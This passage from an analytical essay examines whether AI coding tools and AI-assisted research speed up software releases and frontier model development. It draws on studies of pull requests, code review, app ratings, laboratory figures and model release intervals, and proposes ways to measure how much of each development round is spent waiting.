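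Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by a further 20 per cent, well above that limit, because they also help to assemble commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over later steps. Their model, which they call highly stylised, fits two numbers to five data points, so it can't establish much. Still, it illustrates why a limit calculated from one generation of tools is a poor guide to the limit for the next.

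Software also needs people to use it after release. New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not grow, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have no more time to try apps than before. Either way, a developer who relies on users to judge each version gets no more feedback by releasing many more apps. When twice as many apps share the same number of ratings, the average app takes twice as long to collect enough of them.

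The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to speed. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to look for AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States and that this raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. If those functions had taken no human time, and writing functions were the whole job, output could have risen by 41 per cent. AI evidently wrote a good deal of code that developers could have written themselves in not much more time than they spent explaining what they wanted and checking the result.

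### Twice as many changes, but no shorter wait

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

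AI probably caused only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to the tools, most of which built up over months of use. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one indistinguishable from zero, but both probably understate an effect that grows with use. Developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

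In the same study, the company's monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. On average, each doubling of spending went with about 13 per cent more pull requests. Even this measure of pure activity grew far more slowly than spending, though spending isn't the same as computing power, and some of the money went on learning to use the tool.

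The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by shifting reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 39 per cent of pull requests before the change and 21 per cent after it.

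Pull requests that people commented on were not finished any faster. Nine in ten of them used to be finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time rose to 114 hours at its worst point in 2025 and was still about 73 hours in 2026. These figures describe the slower pull requests, not the average. But He and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those that the company labelled as AI-written took about 3 per cent less time from the first commit to the request for review, but about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the end.

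A company can double its output by working on twice as many code changes at once, even if each takes as long as before, provided the changes don't depend on one another. If each change had to build on the reviewed version of the last, the company would gain almost nothing from writing code faster.

Other projects have shortened the wait by skipping review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source software and found that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. These pull requests were also merged faster than others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed a steady 80 per cent of those without signs of AI, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower.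 The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30.

Skipping a review removes a wait, but whether it speeds up improvement depends on what the review would have caught. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many repairs within two weeks. These results are mildly reassuring, but neither measure would detect code that becomes hard to maintain a year later. The company's bug-fix pull requests also grew faster than its pull requests overall. Without access to its fault records, the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

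### What the AI laboratories report

AI companies would be a better test than ordinary software firms because their product can help make its own successor, but their published figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025", while its figure for code merged per day uses 2024 as the baseline. Fortune (2026) says the comparison is with the years before 2025. If output was already rising in that period, it can't be exactly eight times all three baselines.

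The same article repeats Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges. If engineers now merge eight times as much code as they used to, the part Claude did not write could be up to 1.6 times their former total. It seems more likely that Anthropic's attribution misses some of Claude's code, or that other automatic tools produce part of the rest, than that engineers are writing more by hand. Neither figure measures how long it takes for an idea to become a tested improvement.

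Surveys ask people more directly how much faster they work with AI. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. In an earlier randomised trial, experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower when they used AI. That trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show what AI can do now, but it is still a good reason to time people's work instead of asking them about it.

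Anthropic also reports how much faster Claude can make a piece of model-training code run, which is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude made training and checking ten times as fast in the round with eight days of computing and two of waiting, the round would shrink from ten days to 2.8, and the loop would run 3.6 times as fast. As with faster hardware, the two days of waiting would limit the speed-up to five times. Most such results would speed up a developer's loop by less than that, because a program that trains a small model quickly on one chip may be of no use on thousands.

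Results on harder research tasks are mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of recent system cards (the reports developers publish about new models), the models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but often failed at complex debugging. In a separate comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. Better decisions could raise the gain from each round, but the win rate doesn't show by how much, because a model could win 64 per cent of comparisons by choosing only slightly better experiments.

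In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Alongside an eightfold increase in code, that result fits the pattern at ordinary software firms. Amdahl's law implies that if speeding up one part of the work eightfold makes the whole less than twice as fast, that part made up less than 57 per cent of the work. The earlier warnings apply even more strongly here, because AI inflates lines of code more than any other measure.

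OpenAI's figures suggest that people are one of the remaining constraints. In September 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an article on the computer security news site Help Net Security, reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. The resulting delay depends on how quickly someone responds, which this figure doesn't measure. An agent that gets help within five minutes loses little time, but one that asks at midnight and gets no answer until an engineer arrives at nine waits longer than the task itself takes.

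### The time between models

A company's model release dates are public, so they offer a rough measure of how long its rounds take. The result depends on which models are counted. A reasonable rule is to count a model if it was the strongest the company had offered to the general public at the time, and to leave out smaller versions and restricted previews.

For Anthropic, that gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, followed by Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is five new models in twelve months, or one every 2.4 months. Sonnet 4.5 is a doubtful case because it is a mid-range model, though it was strong at coding. Without it, the average interval is three months.

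The intervals showed no sign of getting shorter during that year. The first three averaged about 2.3 months and the last two 2.5, while the world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled. But five intervals, dated only to the month, are too few to show a trend, and Anthropic's computing power may have grown at a different rate from the world's. At most, the dates rule out the simplest version of the old argument, in which tripling the computing power would have cut the interval to a third.

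A round of development can also last longer than the interval between releases. The final training run of GPT-4.5 alone probably took between three and five and a half months, longer than Anthropic's average interval. If a model takes nine months to develop and a new one appears every 2.4 months, a company must have three or four in development at once.

The size of the improvement varies too. By the same rule, Claude Opus 4.8 is the seventh new model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an average gain of about 2.3 points per new model, but the last gain was only one point. A company that releases smaller updates more often can halve the time between releases without improving its models any faster.

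Many other things affect a release date. A company may hurry to answer a competitor, hold back a finished model because it lacks the chips to serve customers, or need time for safety tests. Safety concerns caused some unusually visible delays in 2026. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Later in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

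Pauses of this kind lengthen the interval regardless of the hardware. A two-week pause adds about a fifth to an interval of 2.4 months. An estimate of how fast a laboratory could go should exclude the pauses, but an estimate of how fast it does go should count them as waiting, since a decision about safety can depend on tests and discussions that take people time.

### Measuring the waiting share

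No AI laboratory has published what share of each round it spends waiting. For Cursor's Composer, which learns from users' reactions, a guess based on the company's account is 20 to 40 per cent, but there is nothing comparable for a frontier model. Outsiders have estimated how OpenAI divided its research computing between experiments and final training runs, but those estimates don't measure how long anyone waited for a result.

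Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like AI companies to publish. They found no figures for company spending on running AI systems as researchers, and only minimal estimates of spending on data. They also ask for spending on experiments by field and over time, staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and the computing power used to train models since 2024. Most of this information would help settle whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration.

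Even complete accounts would probably not show the waiting share. Cunningham and colleagues use the share of spending on an input to estimate how strongly research output depends on it. This is sound under their assumptions, because a company that minimises its costs will spend more on whatever helps most. But a long wait can cost very little. The week-long trial of a spam filter takes up 96 per cent of the round but costs the company almost nothing, so it would barely appear in the accounts.

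Measuring this requires a record of times. GitHub stores when each event happened, so He and colleagues could split the time for each pull request into writing, waiting for a reviewer, and review. An AI laboratory's systems presumably record when a researcher submits an experiment, when the chips start and finish, and when someone begins the next experiment. The laboratory could use these records to calculate how much of each round passed with no computation that the next step depended on. It would have to trace those dependencies, since chips working on another project don't shorten the wait for this one. It could publish the percentage without revealing what any experiment was about.

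An experiment would be more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which they admit would be expensive. To measure waiting, a laboratory could run randomly chosen experiments at twice the usual speed and time the whole round. Halving the computing time shortens a round by a fraction

(1 − w)/2,

where *w* is the waiting share. A round that became 40 per cent shorter would therefore imply a waiting share of 20 per cent, and one that became 10 per cent shorter would imply 80 per cent. The laboratory would have to choose work that really does finish in half the time on more or faster chips, or it would mistake the limits of parallel computing for waiting.

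The number of rounds needed depends on the size of the reduction. Suppose the length of a round typically differs from the average by half of that average. By the usual rule for such tests, detecting a 40 per cent reduction in length takes about 25 rounds in each group, and detecting a 10 per cent reduction takes about 400. A laboratory that runs thousands of small experiments could complete either test within weeks. It trains only a few frontier models a year, too few for either test, so for those it would have to assume that large projects resemble small ones or rely on records of how long projects took.

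As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice as much of both. Suppose a manager expects 1.2 times the progress from more researchers, 1.3 times from more computing power, and 2 times from both together. The separate gains multiply to only 1.56, so each input is holding back the other. If doubling both would give much less than double the progress, something else is in short supply, possibly coordination, good ideas or outside feedback, and a follow-up question could help identify which. The answers would still be opinions, with the same weakness as the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported.

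Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial in which some researchers work with a better model than others. Such a trial could test directly whether one more index point of capability raises research productivity by 15 per cent, the increase needed for self-sustaining acceleration in their analysis. The trial would be more useful if it also measured how long each project took to reach a tested result. If the researchers with the better model wrote their code sooner but got their results no sooner, the model would have sped up a step that was not holding them back.
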